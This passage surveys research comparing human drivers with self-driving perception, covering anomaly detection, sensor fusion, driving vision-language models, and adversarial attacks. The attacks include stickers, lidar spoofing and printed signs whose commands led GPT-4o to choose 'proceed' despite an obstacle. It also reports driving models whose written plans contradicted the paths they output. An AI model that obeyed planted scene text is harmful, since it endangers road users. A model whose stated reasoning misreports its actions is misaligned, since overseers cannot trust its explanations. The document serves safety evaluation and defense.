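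Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can give machines human limits, as Elsayed and colleagues did by adding a layer that imitated the eye. They can give people a machine's limits, as Zhou and Firestone did by restricting them to fixed lists of labels. They can also adapt the task to each. For example, people can recognize an object from a small part of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply when the part shrinks below a critical size. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually, but it showed the same sharp drop when researchers used parts chosen for the networks.

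Some differences remain after such adjustments. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same. People find this trivial, but nine convolutional networks trained on the task performed at or near chance. The limits of human eyesight couldn't explain the difference, since people did better, and neither could a restricted list of labels, since the only possible answers were "same" and "different". Some researchers attributed failures on such visual reasoning tasks to the networks' lack of feedback connections, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that these connections might not be necessary. A test can therefore show that particular networks lack an ability without showing why they lack it or that all similar networks must lack it.

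*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports that vision-language models did badly at judging a surface's slant from its texture. Yet in four such models, the features in the vision component correlated strongly with the true geometry. The models had the relevant information but failed to turn it into correct answers, which looking at their answers alone would not have shown.

Road safety depends on performance. A driver's ability to recognize pedestrians doesn't protect them if the driver is looking elsewhere, and an accurate representation in a network doesn't protect them if the planner never receives it. Competence matters for choosing a remedy. If the network already contains the information, developers may only need to retrain a later stage, as Xie and Alanwar did with the predictor. Otherwise, they may need different training data or another sensor.

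Most of the image experiments also differ from driving in ways that affect both people and machines. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that a driver scanning for pedestrians can't set aside everything else they know about how pedestrians look and behave, while an algorithm has only the skills it was trained to develop but doesn't tire. A still photograph doesn't show people motion or what happened a moment earlier, and a flash of 63 milliseconds prevents a second look. A single photograph also lacks the earlier frames, tracks, map, radar and lidar that a self-driving car would use. Results from single images are therefore better evidence of how a camera network can fail than of how often a complete car will.

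Such tests leave out the time before a hazard becomes visible, when a careful driver might have had an advantage over the car in the Santa Monica collision. A still image of the girl stepping out would probably reveal little difference between people and the car's detector. Song and Wolfe's method could measure any such advantage by stopping the recording two seconds before she appeared, then comparing where drivers expected a hazard with where the software assigned a risk.

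## Tests on rare and degraded inputs

Comparisons on ordinary photographs leave out inputs unlike anything in the training data. This section separates these inputs into four kinds, because software fails on them in different ways and people cope with some kinds much better than with others.

| Kind of input | Road example | What a human driver would probably do | How the software may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
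| Known object in an odd form | A truck lying on its side across two lanes | Stop, with or without recognizing a truck | Every class scores too low, so the detector drops the truck |
| Object of no known class | A sofa that has fallen off a trailer | Brake or steer around it | The network labels the sofa as road |
| Familiar scene, degraded sensor | Low sun shining straight at the car | Lower the visor and slow down, perhaps not enough | The detector misses people it would normally find |
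| Familiar object, unexpected behavior | A cyclist who wobbles and falls | Leave more room at the first wobble | The predictor extends the cyclist's path straight ahead |

People have a clear advantage with the truck and the sofa, because they can see that an object is solid without identifying it. Glare and fog impair both human eyes and cameras, so a driver may fail for much the same reason as the software. NHTSA has investigated Tesla's camera-based system over crashes in such conditions.

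*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) sorts corner cases into only two categories, new objects and changed conditions. The falling cyclist fits neither, because the bicycle is familiar and the image is clear. A check for strange images would probably miss it, but a check on the predicted path might catch it. Shu and colleagues estimate the moment after which a predicted path becomes unreliable, and they suggest using an early cutoff to find situations that the predictor has not learned well.

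### How software detects unfamiliar objects

An out-of-distribution detector gives each image, or each pixel, a score for how unusual it is. The method that takes the least computation subtracts the network's confidence, which is its highest class probability, from 1. If the network gives a patch of the image a 55% probability of being road and a lower probability for every other class, the score is 0.45. This works only if unfamiliar objects make the network less confident, and often they don't.

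Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose there are two equally common classes, car and road, and z stands for the features that a network computes from a patch. Then

P(car | z) = p(z | car) / (p(z | car) + p(z | road))

If the two densities on the right are 0.9 and 0.1 for an ordinary car, the result is 90% for "car". If they are 0.000009 and 0.000001 for a sofa, the result is still 90%, even though the sofa's features are 100,000 times less common. Dividing by the total removes the information about how common the features are, and softmax has the same effect.

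A strange object can even be classified as a car with higher confidence than a real car. Training places a boundary between the classes, and confidence grows with distance from it. With two classes, a difference of 2 between the raw scores gives 88% confidence, a difference of 4 gives 98%, and a difference of 8 gives 99.97%. An object whose features lie farther out on the "car" side than those of any car in the training data therefore gets very high confidence.

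Methods based on feature distance or density keep the total that the division removes. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) computes this total, the overall density, with normalizing flows, which are networks that reversibly transform a complicated distribution into simple bell curves. In the example above, the overall density is 0.5 for the car and 0.000005 for the sofa, so the sofa stands out. The flows score each location separately, so *SAFe* then averages the scores within object outlines drawn by SAM3, a general-purpose segmentation network.

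PixOOD, another method of this type, stores 1,000 typical feature vectors for each class. For each class, it combines a patch's distance to the nearest stored vector with the network's raw score, and it flags the patch if no class is a good fit. Both methods measure only how unusual something is, so they can also flag a harmless chalk drawing on the road.

Reconstruction methods generate a new image from the network's labels and compare it with the photograph. If the network has labeled a sofa as road, the new image shows asphalt where the photograph shows the sofa. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues note in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) that these methods tend to raise false alarms on complex or repetitive textures.

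Developers can also train a detector on street scenes with foreign objects pasted in. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that this teaches networks to look for unfamiliar textures. A traffic cone has a familiar texture and is harmless at the roadside, but it is a hazard in the middle of a lane. They therefore made more than 6,000 training images by taking objects that already belonged to street scenes and placing them on the road. Their detector did very well on large anomalies but worse on small, isolated obstacles. They attribute the weaker result to the detector's reliance on scene layout.

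### Benchmark scores for road anomalies

Anomaly benchmarks mostly use average precision, here calculated over pixels and given in percent. A second measure, the false positive rate at 95% detection, is the share of ordinary pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

| Benchmark | Contents | Earlier average precision | Recent average precision |
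|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | Larger objects anywhere in the scene | 49.1 (PEBAL, 2022) | 96.6 (LARAD, 2026) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | Small objects on the road | 5.0 (PEBAL, 2022) | 95.5 (SAFe, 2026) |
| RoadAnomaly | Varied objects in road scenes | 45.1 (PEBAL, 2022) | 96.4 (PixOOD, 2026) |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Small obstacles | 36.6 (SML, 2021) | 93.6 (PixOOD, 2026) |
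| ISSU, static anomalies | Road anomalies, with methods trained on a different dataset | – | 56.4 (RbA, 2023) |

The low scores in the last row suggest that the problem is not close to solved, despite the high scores in the first four. PixOOD has the top score on RoadAnomaly but scored only 11.4 on ISSU's static anomalies. SAFe's score fell from 95.9 on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomalies to 32.1 on ISSU's. Part of such a drop can come from differences between benchmarks in the share of anomalous pixels, which affects average precision. The false positive rate doesn't depend on that share, and SAFe's still rose from 4.1% to 16.9%. At the higher rate, more than 300,000 pixels would be wrongly flagged in a two-megapixel image.

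Small differences between the top methods' scores are weak evidence that one method is better than another. RoadAnomaly has only 60 images, according to *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025), which lists a score of 95.2 for a method called OoDDINO. Mu and colleagues list 87.1 for the same method on the same benchmark. The gap between these two scores is larger than the gap between this year's leading methods.

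The usual scoring also ignores everything outside the road. De Martino and colleagues ran a small version of PixOOD on the 1,203 test images of LostAndFound, where it scored 87.5 under the standard rules. When they counted the whole image, the score fell to 0.2 and the false positive rate rose from 1.8% to 70.5%, because the method flagged large areas beyond the road. A planner could ignore alarms there, but only if it had an accurate outline of the road. Delić and colleagues use SAM3 to find road, sidewalk, vegetation and sky, and cancel all alarms in those areas. On Lost & Found, this raised average precision from 77.2 to 81.3 but also raised the false positive rate from 6.7% to 11.0%, possibly because some road outlines covered real obstacles.

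Speed also limits these methods. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image, and a car at 20 miles per hour travels 69 meters in that time. De Martino and colleagues got PixOOD to process 75 images per second on a computer suitable for a vehicle, but those images were 640 pixels wide, while PixOOD's score of 87.5 came from images 2,048 pixels wide. On a railway benchmark, shrinking the images from 1,792 to 640 pixels lowered one version's score from 43.6 to 39.5 and another's from 56.8 to 10.6.

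### Combining sensors in bad weather

Detecting that conditions have changed is much easier than detecting objects in those conditions. *A Machine Learning Perspective* reports an AUROC above 99% in almost all of its tests on changed conditions, meaning that a randomly chosen degraded image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Software can use a high score as a warning to slow the car down, as a careful driver would in fog, but the score does not show where pedestrians are.

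A second type of sensor might, provided the fog hasn't impaired it too. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians in clear weather and 50% in fog, and a tenth of all pedestrians appear in fog. Each sensor then misses 9.5% overall. If their errors were unrelated, they would both miss the same pedestrian 0.095 × 0.095, or 0.9%, of the time. But even if their errors are unrelated within each kind of weather, they both miss

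0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.2% + 2.5% = 2.7%

That is three times as many, and more than 90% of those misses happen in fog. An engineer who multiplied the two average rates would badly underestimate the danger.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRUISE*, describe a fusion system that adjusts how much it relies on each sensor. It converts camera, lidar and radar data into maps of features seen from above, and compares each location with stored maps from training. A large difference may mean a degraded sensor or just an unfamiliar scene. A vision-language model originally built to find defects in industrial products refines these differences into a heatmap of unreliable areas, and the system weakens the features there. It also gives each sensor an overall weight proportional to

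e^(−Q) + V / 2

where Q is that sensor's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and V is the variance of Q across the sensors.

If glare gives the camera an uncertainty of 0.9, while lidar has 0.1 and radar 0.2, the camera's weight falls to 20%, lidar's rises to 42%, and radar's to 38%. If heavy fog raises all three uncertainties to 0.9, each sensor gets a weight of one-third, the same as on a clear day with all three at 0.1. The weights can shift reliance from one sensor to another, but they don't change when every sensor gets worse by the same amount. The heatmap does weaken all the features in fog, but this can't restore a pedestrian whom no sensor registered. Even a camera with the maximum uncertainty of 1 keeps a weight of 18% when lidar and radar have zero uncertainty.

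The researchers tested the system on aiMotive, a dataset of 26,583 annotated frames from real roads. The table gives average precision for detecting objects.

| System | Highway | Urban | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without uncertainty estimates | 75.7 | 61.1 | 73.4 | 41.2 |
| BEVFusion | 76.9 | 58.4 | 73.1 | 44.9 |
| MSMDFusion | 75.6 | 61.8 | 74.2 | 45.0 |
| CRUISE | 76.3 | 63.3 | 76.0 | 44.2 |

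Darkness impairs cameras but not lidar or radar, and CRUISE scored almost as well at night as on the highway. Rain can impair both cameras and lidar, and CRUISE scored far lower in it. Two systems that don't estimate uncertainty this way did slightly better than CRUISE in rain. The rainy recordings may have been harder for other reasons, such as the roads or the traffic, but errors shared between sensors would produce this pattern.

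The system performed much better with simulated faults. It scored about 66 with blurred, overexposed or underexposed camera images and with noisy lidar data, while the best competing method for estimating uncertainty averaged 64.0. Each reported fault affected only the camera or only the lidar, which is the situation in which fusion helps most.

Some of the results are hard to interpret. On DeLiVER, a second dataset, CRUISE scored 54.3 in fog and 52.3 in sunshine, so the dataset's fog probably does little to the sensors. The paper also reports two different overall scores for the full system on normal aiMotive data, 68.4 and 73.4. Processing each frame takes 0.64 to 0.70 seconds, during which a car going 20 miles per hour travels about six meters.

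### Vision-language models on odd scenes

A vision-language model is trained on huge collections of images and text, so it may recognize a sofa on the road even if no driving dataset contains one. In CRUISE, adding the vision-language model raised the average score under simulated faults from 63.6 to 65.9. Wang and colleagues attribute only 0.01 to 0.02 seconds of the delay to it, although they calculate that it does two and a half times as much computation per sensor as the perception network does per frame. They also warn that such models can be overconfident and describe things that are not there.

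For anomaly segmentation, the advantage is less clear. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a method that uses CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and needs no examples of anomalies for training. With text prompts for unusual objects, the method scored 75.0 on Lost & Found, well below PixOOD's 93.6. Delić and colleagues point out that an earlier method of this kind relies on a manually written list of concepts. Such a list has some of the same limits as a fixed set of classes.

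CODA, a collection of real road scenes with unusual objects, was originally a test for object detectors. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) describes CODA-LM, a 2024 version for vision-language models. Models must describe the scene and a marked object, and suggest what the driver should do. A model tuned for this test matched GPT-4V. That result is now only of historical interest because newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4V.

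More recent tests have such models plan a path. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 uncommon scenarios that the team recorded over two years, including road closures, accidents and bad weather. It scores each planned path from 0 for a crash to 10 for a path like an expert's. A safe path that ignored the navigation instruction got about 4. Three driving models that don't write out their reasoning averaged between 2.7 and 3.5, while four that do averaged between 3.1 and 5.1, with Alpamayo 2 scoring highest. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general-purpose model without special training for driving, scored 4.2.

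These models handle odd scenes better than the older designs, though still far from expert level. The improvement may come from their size or training data rather than their written reasoning. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the part of Alpamayo 2 that produces the path, the score hardly changed, going from 5.06 to 5.10.

The test also found that a model's written plan could contradict the path it output. For example, a model could write that the right side of the lane was closed and that it would slow down and steer left, then output a path that continued straight ahead at the same speed. Depending on the model, the written actions and the path disagreed in 50% to 97% of scenarios. For eight of the ten models, a path computed from the written actions, using a simple model of the car's motion, scored better than the path the model output. Human drivers misjudge closed lanes too,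 but a driver who has decided to slow down will normally do it. The mismatch also means that engineers can't rely on the text to explain why the car moved as it did.

In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) edited hazards into real street images and asked a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to choose among five strategies, such as slowing down or yielding. It chose an acceptable one in 52% of cases and was not cautious enough in 46%. When a second model first wrote a short note about the hazard, these figures improved to 71% and 29%. However, the second model had a list of the hazard types used to build the test, and a car on the road could meet a new type of hazard that is not on any such list.

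Large models are often too slow to control a car directly. Chen and colleagues' system consults one on a remote server but leaves braking and steering to a faster onboard planner, because a late answer can be useless or even harmful. A second's delay may be acceptable if there is a sofa 100 meters ahead, but not if a cyclist falls in front of the car, when a human driver would react sooner.

### How often odd scenes occur

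Researchers choose odd scenes for a benchmark on purpose, so its scores are not failure rates for normal driving. Software that failed in 20% of scenes of a certain kind would get the same score however often cars meet such scenes on the road. It would fail once every 15,000 miles on average if a car met one every 3,000 miles, but only once every 1.5 million miles if a car met one every 300,000 miles.

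In *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo paper, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of driving records for rare situations such as animals on the road, cyclists losing control and workers directing traffic. Their automatic search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of all miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 200 million miles would cover around 60,000 miles in such situations.

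This figure is probably too low for the inputs that matter most here. The search relied heavily on labels automatically assigned by software, including detected objects and their tracks. If the software never detected the sofa, a rule that looks for debris would not find it. The researchers also picked some scenes by hand and used Gemini to search for unusual objects, which would catch some but not all of these omissions.

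The resulting public dataset has 4,021 segments. Human raters scored three possible paths for each test scene from 0 to 10, and a model's score depends on how closely its path matches a highly rated one. The lowest possible score is 4, even for a car that turns right when every rated path turns left, so the 7.99 scored by the best of the 2025 entries with detailed reports is less impressive than it sounds. *nuReasoning* (2026) offers a larger set of 20,000 clips, with human-checked explanations of the right decision. Ma and colleagues point out that more data solves only part of the problem, because dangerous events make up a smaller share of the data as scenes become more complex.

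### Whether an error changes the drive

Most anomaly benchmarks score pixels, so their scores don't show whether a missed sofa was in the car's lane or on the far side of a barrier. Luo and colleagues measured how hazards affect the planned path. They made 3,181 pairs of scenes from nuScenes, each consisting of an original and a version with an added hazard, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian stepping out. They compared the paths that seven research planners produced for the two versions.

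The planners' paths entered the hazard area in 78% to 92% of the edited scenes. The hazard evidently affected the networks' calculations, because the paths shifted by an average of 1.3 to 2.2 meters, but they often shifted in the wrong direction or not far enough. The planner whose paths shifted most still entered the hazard area 79% of the time.

These percentages are not crash rates. The test was open-loop, so the planners could not correct their paths. Software drew the boundaries of the hazard areas. Artifacts in the edited images may also have affected the planners' output, though human reviewers approved 163 of 168 edits. The test did not compare the planners with human drivers, so it does not show how many of these hazards an attentive driver would have avoided.

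Simulations in which the car keeps reacting give much lower figures. In *OpenLongTail* (2026), versions of a driving model with extra training on rare scenes collided in 5.6% of simulated trips overall. They had no collisions in scenes with cyclists or uncommon vehicles, but collided in 12.5% of scenes at complex intersections. Since 12.5% is one in eight, there may have been very few scenes of each type, in which case having no collisions is only weak evidence of safety.

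## Experiments with deliberately deceptive inputs

An attacker can search for the input that a driving model handles worst, whereas a car encounters rare objects and bad weather by chance. Researchers have made driving models err with stickers, printed patches, projected light and written signs, often using changes that would hardly affect a human driver. Far fewer experiments have shown that such errors change how a complete car behaves.

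### Why small changes can mislead a network

A network's raw score for "pedestrian" depends on every value in the image. The gradient of the score gives the rate at which it rises or falls as each value changes. If value i has gradient gᵢ and changes by a small amount δᵢ, then

change in score ≈ Σ gᵢ · δᵢ, summed over every value i

If no value may change by more than ε, the score falls most when every value changes by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, for a total drop of ε · Σ |gᵢ|. Each contribution is tiny, but they all lower the score. With random noise of the same strength, about half of the contributions raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel.

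A color image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 values. If each can shift the "pedestrian" score by 0.00001, the worst perturbation lowers the score by 9.2, while random noise typically changes it by 0.00001 × √921,600, or about 0.01. If "pedestrian" leads the only other class by 4, its confidence is 98%. Random noise leaves that confidence almost unchanged, but the worst perturbation cuts it to about 0.5%. A detector can therefore work well on grainy images and still fail on an equally faint perturbation designed to mislead it.

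Goodfellow and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2014. It does not explain why a perturbation designed for one network often misleads another, which would be surprising if each network's gradients were accidents of its own training. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that a network learns whatever patterns predict the right label in its training images, including faint ones that people ignore, and that adversarial perturbations alter those patterns. To test this, they perturbed each image toward a wrong class, such as a dog toward "cat", gave it that label, and trained a new network only on these images. The new network still classified ordinary photographs much better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes they targeted. This also fits the finding that such perturbations slightly bias people's choices.

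Attackers rarely have access to the software in a commercial car, so it matters whether a pattern designed to fool one network also fools another. A test is white-box if researchers know the target network's internal weights and black-box if they do not. In a black-box test, they usually design the pattern on a different network. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a contest that made this kind of transfer a central goal. Entrants attacked models that answer questions about a road scene from six camera views, and the second phase added a model they could not inspect.

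### Signs and lanes

A deceptive pattern on a real sign has to work from many distances, at many angles and in changing light. According to *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), researchers therefore make larger changes than they would to a digital image, and the results often look unnatural.

The best-known early experiments put stickers on stop signs, which a human driver would still have recognized as stop signs. Eykholt and colleagues reported in 2018 that their pattern hid a sign from a detector about 63.5% of the time within 30 feet. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues repeated the test outdoors and got 61.0%. Related work had already led to headlines in 2017 about stickers confusing self-driving cars, but the detectors were research models, not software from any car on sale.

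Later studies used shadows, laser beams, neon light and reflected light, most of which need particular lighting. Irshad and colleagues instead generated images of rust, cracks and peeling paint, and searched for versions that sign classifiers misread. Real damage of this kind is common and lasts until someone repairs the sign, so a classifier that misreads an artificially rusted sign may also misread signs that nobody has tampered with.

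*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) describes a 2021 attack by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road could make an automated lane-centering system leave its lane within a driver's reaction time. A supervising driver therefore offers little protection. A person who was steering would probably have noticed only a dirty stretch of road.

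### Lidar and fused sensors

Some attacks on lidar send it false laser returns, which add points where nothing exists. Others use solid objects shaped so that the detection software misses them. False returns have no close human equivalent, because a driver doesn't use laser echoes to judge where things are.

Combining sensors makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. A printed pattern changes the camera image without changing the distances that lidar measures. However, *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on objects designed to evade both camera and lidar, and on attacks that mislead a model that combines sensor data through only one of its sensors. Fog can make two sensors miss the same pedestrian by impairing both, and a deliberately shaped object can cause the same joint failure in clear weather.

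### Text that a driving model follows

Vision-language models can read signs, including handwritten ones, so an attacker can try to mislead them with ordinary words. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about six camera views before choosing an action. They added signs with short commands to real street images and counted an attack as successful when the model chose the action the attacker wanted.

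GPT-4o chose the attacker's action in 82% of cases on images that the researchers had not used to design the signs, compared with 2% without a sign. InternVL2.5, a smaller model with public weights, did so in 51% of cases, but it chose that action in 33% of cases even without a sign, so the signs affected it much less. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked.

The researchers then printed their signs and photographed them from a small robot car while another robot blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o produced a command to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the blocking robot, and 93% with a sign beside the route. One output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by the conclusion that the sign showed it was safe. These percentages are for commands generated from photographs, not for collisions.

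GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on when the same word appeared in different colors. A human driver can also misread a sign, but an attentive one would not drive into people on a crosswalk because of a sign reading "Proceed".

Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) reports that models vary substantially in how vulnerable they are to text in images. Text can also do harm without changing the model's decision. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a scene that makes a model reason longer than necessary, which delays its response.

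### Tests on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether sign attacks work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four of five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but did not disclose which four. One car recognized only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both, which made five functions to test.

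The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide signs and designed each one using two research networks, which gave 30 combinations across the five functions. On the roof of a parking structure, they drove past each altered sign three times and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when it should have.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect in any run, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks on networks other than the ones used to design them.

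Both successful attacks targeted the stop-sign function of the same car and kept the sign hidden in all three runs. One of them had worked less than 20% of the time on unfamiliar networks in its original paper. The other four combinations tested against that function failed, as did all six against the car's speed-limit function. The researchers reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

With only three runs per combination, an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail every run about 6% of the time, so three failures do not prove that a car is immune. But 84 failed attacks across 28 combinations are good evidence that these attacks do not work on commercial cars in general.

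The cars also drove at only 5 miles per hour for safety. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 meters at that speed, and less than four seconds at 30 miles per hour. The slow approach gave the software many more chances to recognize each sign, which may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. The paper estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands.

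### Why faking a sign is easier than hiding one

The researchers found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears. They showed a stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. After 60 seconds, the three cars still responded as if the sign were there, whereas object tracking typically drops a lost object within three seconds. The cars cleared the sign from memory only when they passed its location.

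This memory affects hiding and faking in opposite ways. To hide a real sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognize it, because a single recognition is enough for the car to store it. To fake a sign, an attack has to succeed only once. If there are n independent moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, then

chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

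If an attack succeeds 90% of the time at each of 20 moments in a pass, it hides the sign at all 20 moments in 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of passes. An attack that succeeds only 10% of the time at each moment fakes a sign at least once in 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of passes.

The moments in a real pass aren't independent, because consecutive camera frames look similar. If all 20 moments always succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack would work in 90% of passes and the faking attack in 10%. Actual results should fall between these rates and the rates for independent moments.

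An average success rate can also hide where an attack fails. Suppose a pattern always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half, so its average success rate is 50%. If the car remembers every sign it detects, a pattern meant to hide a sign will always fail, because the car detects the sign in the near half, while a pattern meant to fake a sign will always succeed, because the car has already detected the fake in the far half.

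Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas to reassess the three attacks. The table compares their results for stop signs with the results on the commercial cars. The last two columns are for white-box tests on research networks.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar networks, original paper | Commercial combinations in which it worked | Average success per frame | Calculated success with sign memory |
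|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues, 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The calculation assumes that the minimum time a car must see a sign to store it is between a twentieth of a second and a full second. The memory experiment showed that one second is enough but did not find the minimum.

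Zhao and colleagues also designed an attack that fakes signs. In the white-box tests, their hiding attack looked about three times as effective as their faking attack when judged frame by frame. When the calculation includes sign memory, the faking attack succeeds 88% of the time and the hiding attack 45%. The researchers did not try fake signs on the commercial cars, so this reversal is only a calculation.

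Sign memory cannot fully explain why the attacks did so badly on real cars. The car without sign memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and two attacks defeated a car that has it. Differences between the commercial and research networks probably matter too.

A driver can forget a sign, much as some drivers seemed to forget a motorcycle in the "saw but forgot" experiments. A car that stores each sign until it passes the sign's location is much less likely to lose one, but it also stores a false sign for just as long.

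### When a misled model changes the car's path

Whether a car displays a sign is only indirect evidence of whether it stops. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tests patterns on pedestrians' T-shirts in simulation and measures the detector's output separately from whether the car stops.

For a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues filmed printed stop signs at distances from 45 meters down to 4 and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. They then used those rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and realistic braking. The most effective of five published attacks hid the sign 71.2% of the time, but none of the five made the simulated car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, in ten runs at each speed.

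The attacks worked best from far away, where missing the sign did no harm. A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 meters to stop. Between 15 and 20 meters from the sign, one detector found the sign in 90.4% of frames despite the attack, so the tracker registered it in time for the car to brake.

Attackers can adapt by redesigning their attacks for the distances that matter for braking. In tests, this raised the share of runs in which the car crossed the line by about 70 percentage points on average. With one detector, the car crossed the line in 10% of runs at 25 miles per hour and in all runs at 35, when it needs more room to stop.

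The results of the original attacks also depended on the simulated car. In further tests at 35 miles per hour with different tracker settings and braking strengths, one of these attacks caused violations in 18% of runs on average. An earlier T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to simulated collisions in 47% of runs in its original form and 82% after a redesign.

Wong and colleagues used printed patches to attack three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator. All three were research systems that steer by camera, and the patches could not be changed once the car was moving. A patch on the road made all three systems stop when they should have driven on. A patch of random noise had no effect on the one system they tested it on.

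Steering attacks were much less successful. In two of the systems, patches changed the direction the network chose, but the car stayed in its lane. Both systems have a rule that overrides the network when its path points too far from the next GPS waypoint, and a separate controller that smooths the steering. When the researchers switched off the GPS rule in one system, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. In the other system, the car stayed on course without the rule, probably because of the controller.

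In at least 30% of locations in the simulated town, the GPS rule alone made a steering attack on the first system impossible. Earlier research found that these rules can cause errors in normal driving. They also did nothing to prevent false stops, because a GPS waypoint indicates where the road goes but not whether something is blocking it.

End-to-end planners have had mixed results against deceptive inputs. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested several on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. One patch design, used across many scenes, raised the share of one planner's paths that came dangerously close to a collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. In the one recording the paper examines separately, no path left the road or went the wrong way, and the main danger was hitting something ahead. The benchmark scores each planned path without letting other road users react to it, so the results show unsafe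 plans rather than crashes.

### Tests on moving hardware

Nguyen, Lee and Husain tested attacks on small, undefended robots that use one camera to follow a track at one to two meters per second. They ran each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack per run. In one experiment, they projected false lane lines onto the track. The robot's steering commands shifted by an average of 0.27 from normal driving, compared with 0.72 when the researchers overwrote the commands directly.

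Projected lines could also mislead a person, because they look like real lane markings. The robot's network processed the image as its developers intended, but the markings were false. This failure is therefore more like a human driver's error than the failures caused by sticker attacks are.

Most of the other attacks assumed that someone had already broken into the robot's software. One of them digitally altered every third camera image and shifted the steering by 0.42. The paper's settings allowed changes of up to about 57 steps out of 255, which is far from subtle. Computing the alterations also overloaded the processor and cut the frame rate by 68.5%. The lost frames were probably not the main cause of the steering error, because other attacks that cut the frame rate by about 75% shifted the steering by less than 0.1.

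*Beyond Crash* (2026) reports much finer control over a physical test vehicle. The vehicle's instructions were always to go straight, but the researchers showed its camera a phone screen that switched between patches for left, straight and right. In both test environments, the steering followed the complete sequence, despite camera noise and changes in lighting. A vehicle with a GPS rule like those in Wong and colleagues' simulations might not have made some of these turns.

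Neither experiment used a full-size car in traffic. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that could narrow this gap by linking simulated attacks to real vehicles, including Tesla's Model 3. The platform also records each time a human driver takes over. Tests of this kind could show how many of the software's errors a supervising driver catches.

### Defenses and their limits

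Adversarial training adds perturbed images with correct labels to the training data, so the network learns to depend less on the patterns that attacks exploit. Irshad and colleagues found that training on their artificially worn signs also improved recognition of signs with real damage. But protection against one kind of attack may not extend to others. In *Off the Rails*, a planner trained on altered images lost only 10.2% of its score when the researchers added a physical patch, but it remained highly vulnerable to digital perturbations.

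Other defenses try to remove the perturbation before the detector processes the image, for example by reconstructing the scene with a generative network. This takes time, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that computationally heavy defenses can cause timing problems on a vehicle's limited hardware. Provable defenses guarantee the right answer against any patch up to a certain size, but not against larger patches or other types of attack.

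A network's uncertainty estimate offers little protection against deliberate deception, because altering an input can make the network confident in a wrong answer. Conformal prediction doesn't solve this, because an attacker chooses inputs unlike the held-out data used to calibrate it.

When a car remembers signs it has detected, a defense against hiding attacks only has to restore the sign at one moment. A defense against fake signs has to block every false detection, because the car could remember any that gets through. Suppose a fake sign would always be detected without a defense, and the defense blocks 95% of false detections over 20 independent moments. At least one false detection still gets through in 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of passes.

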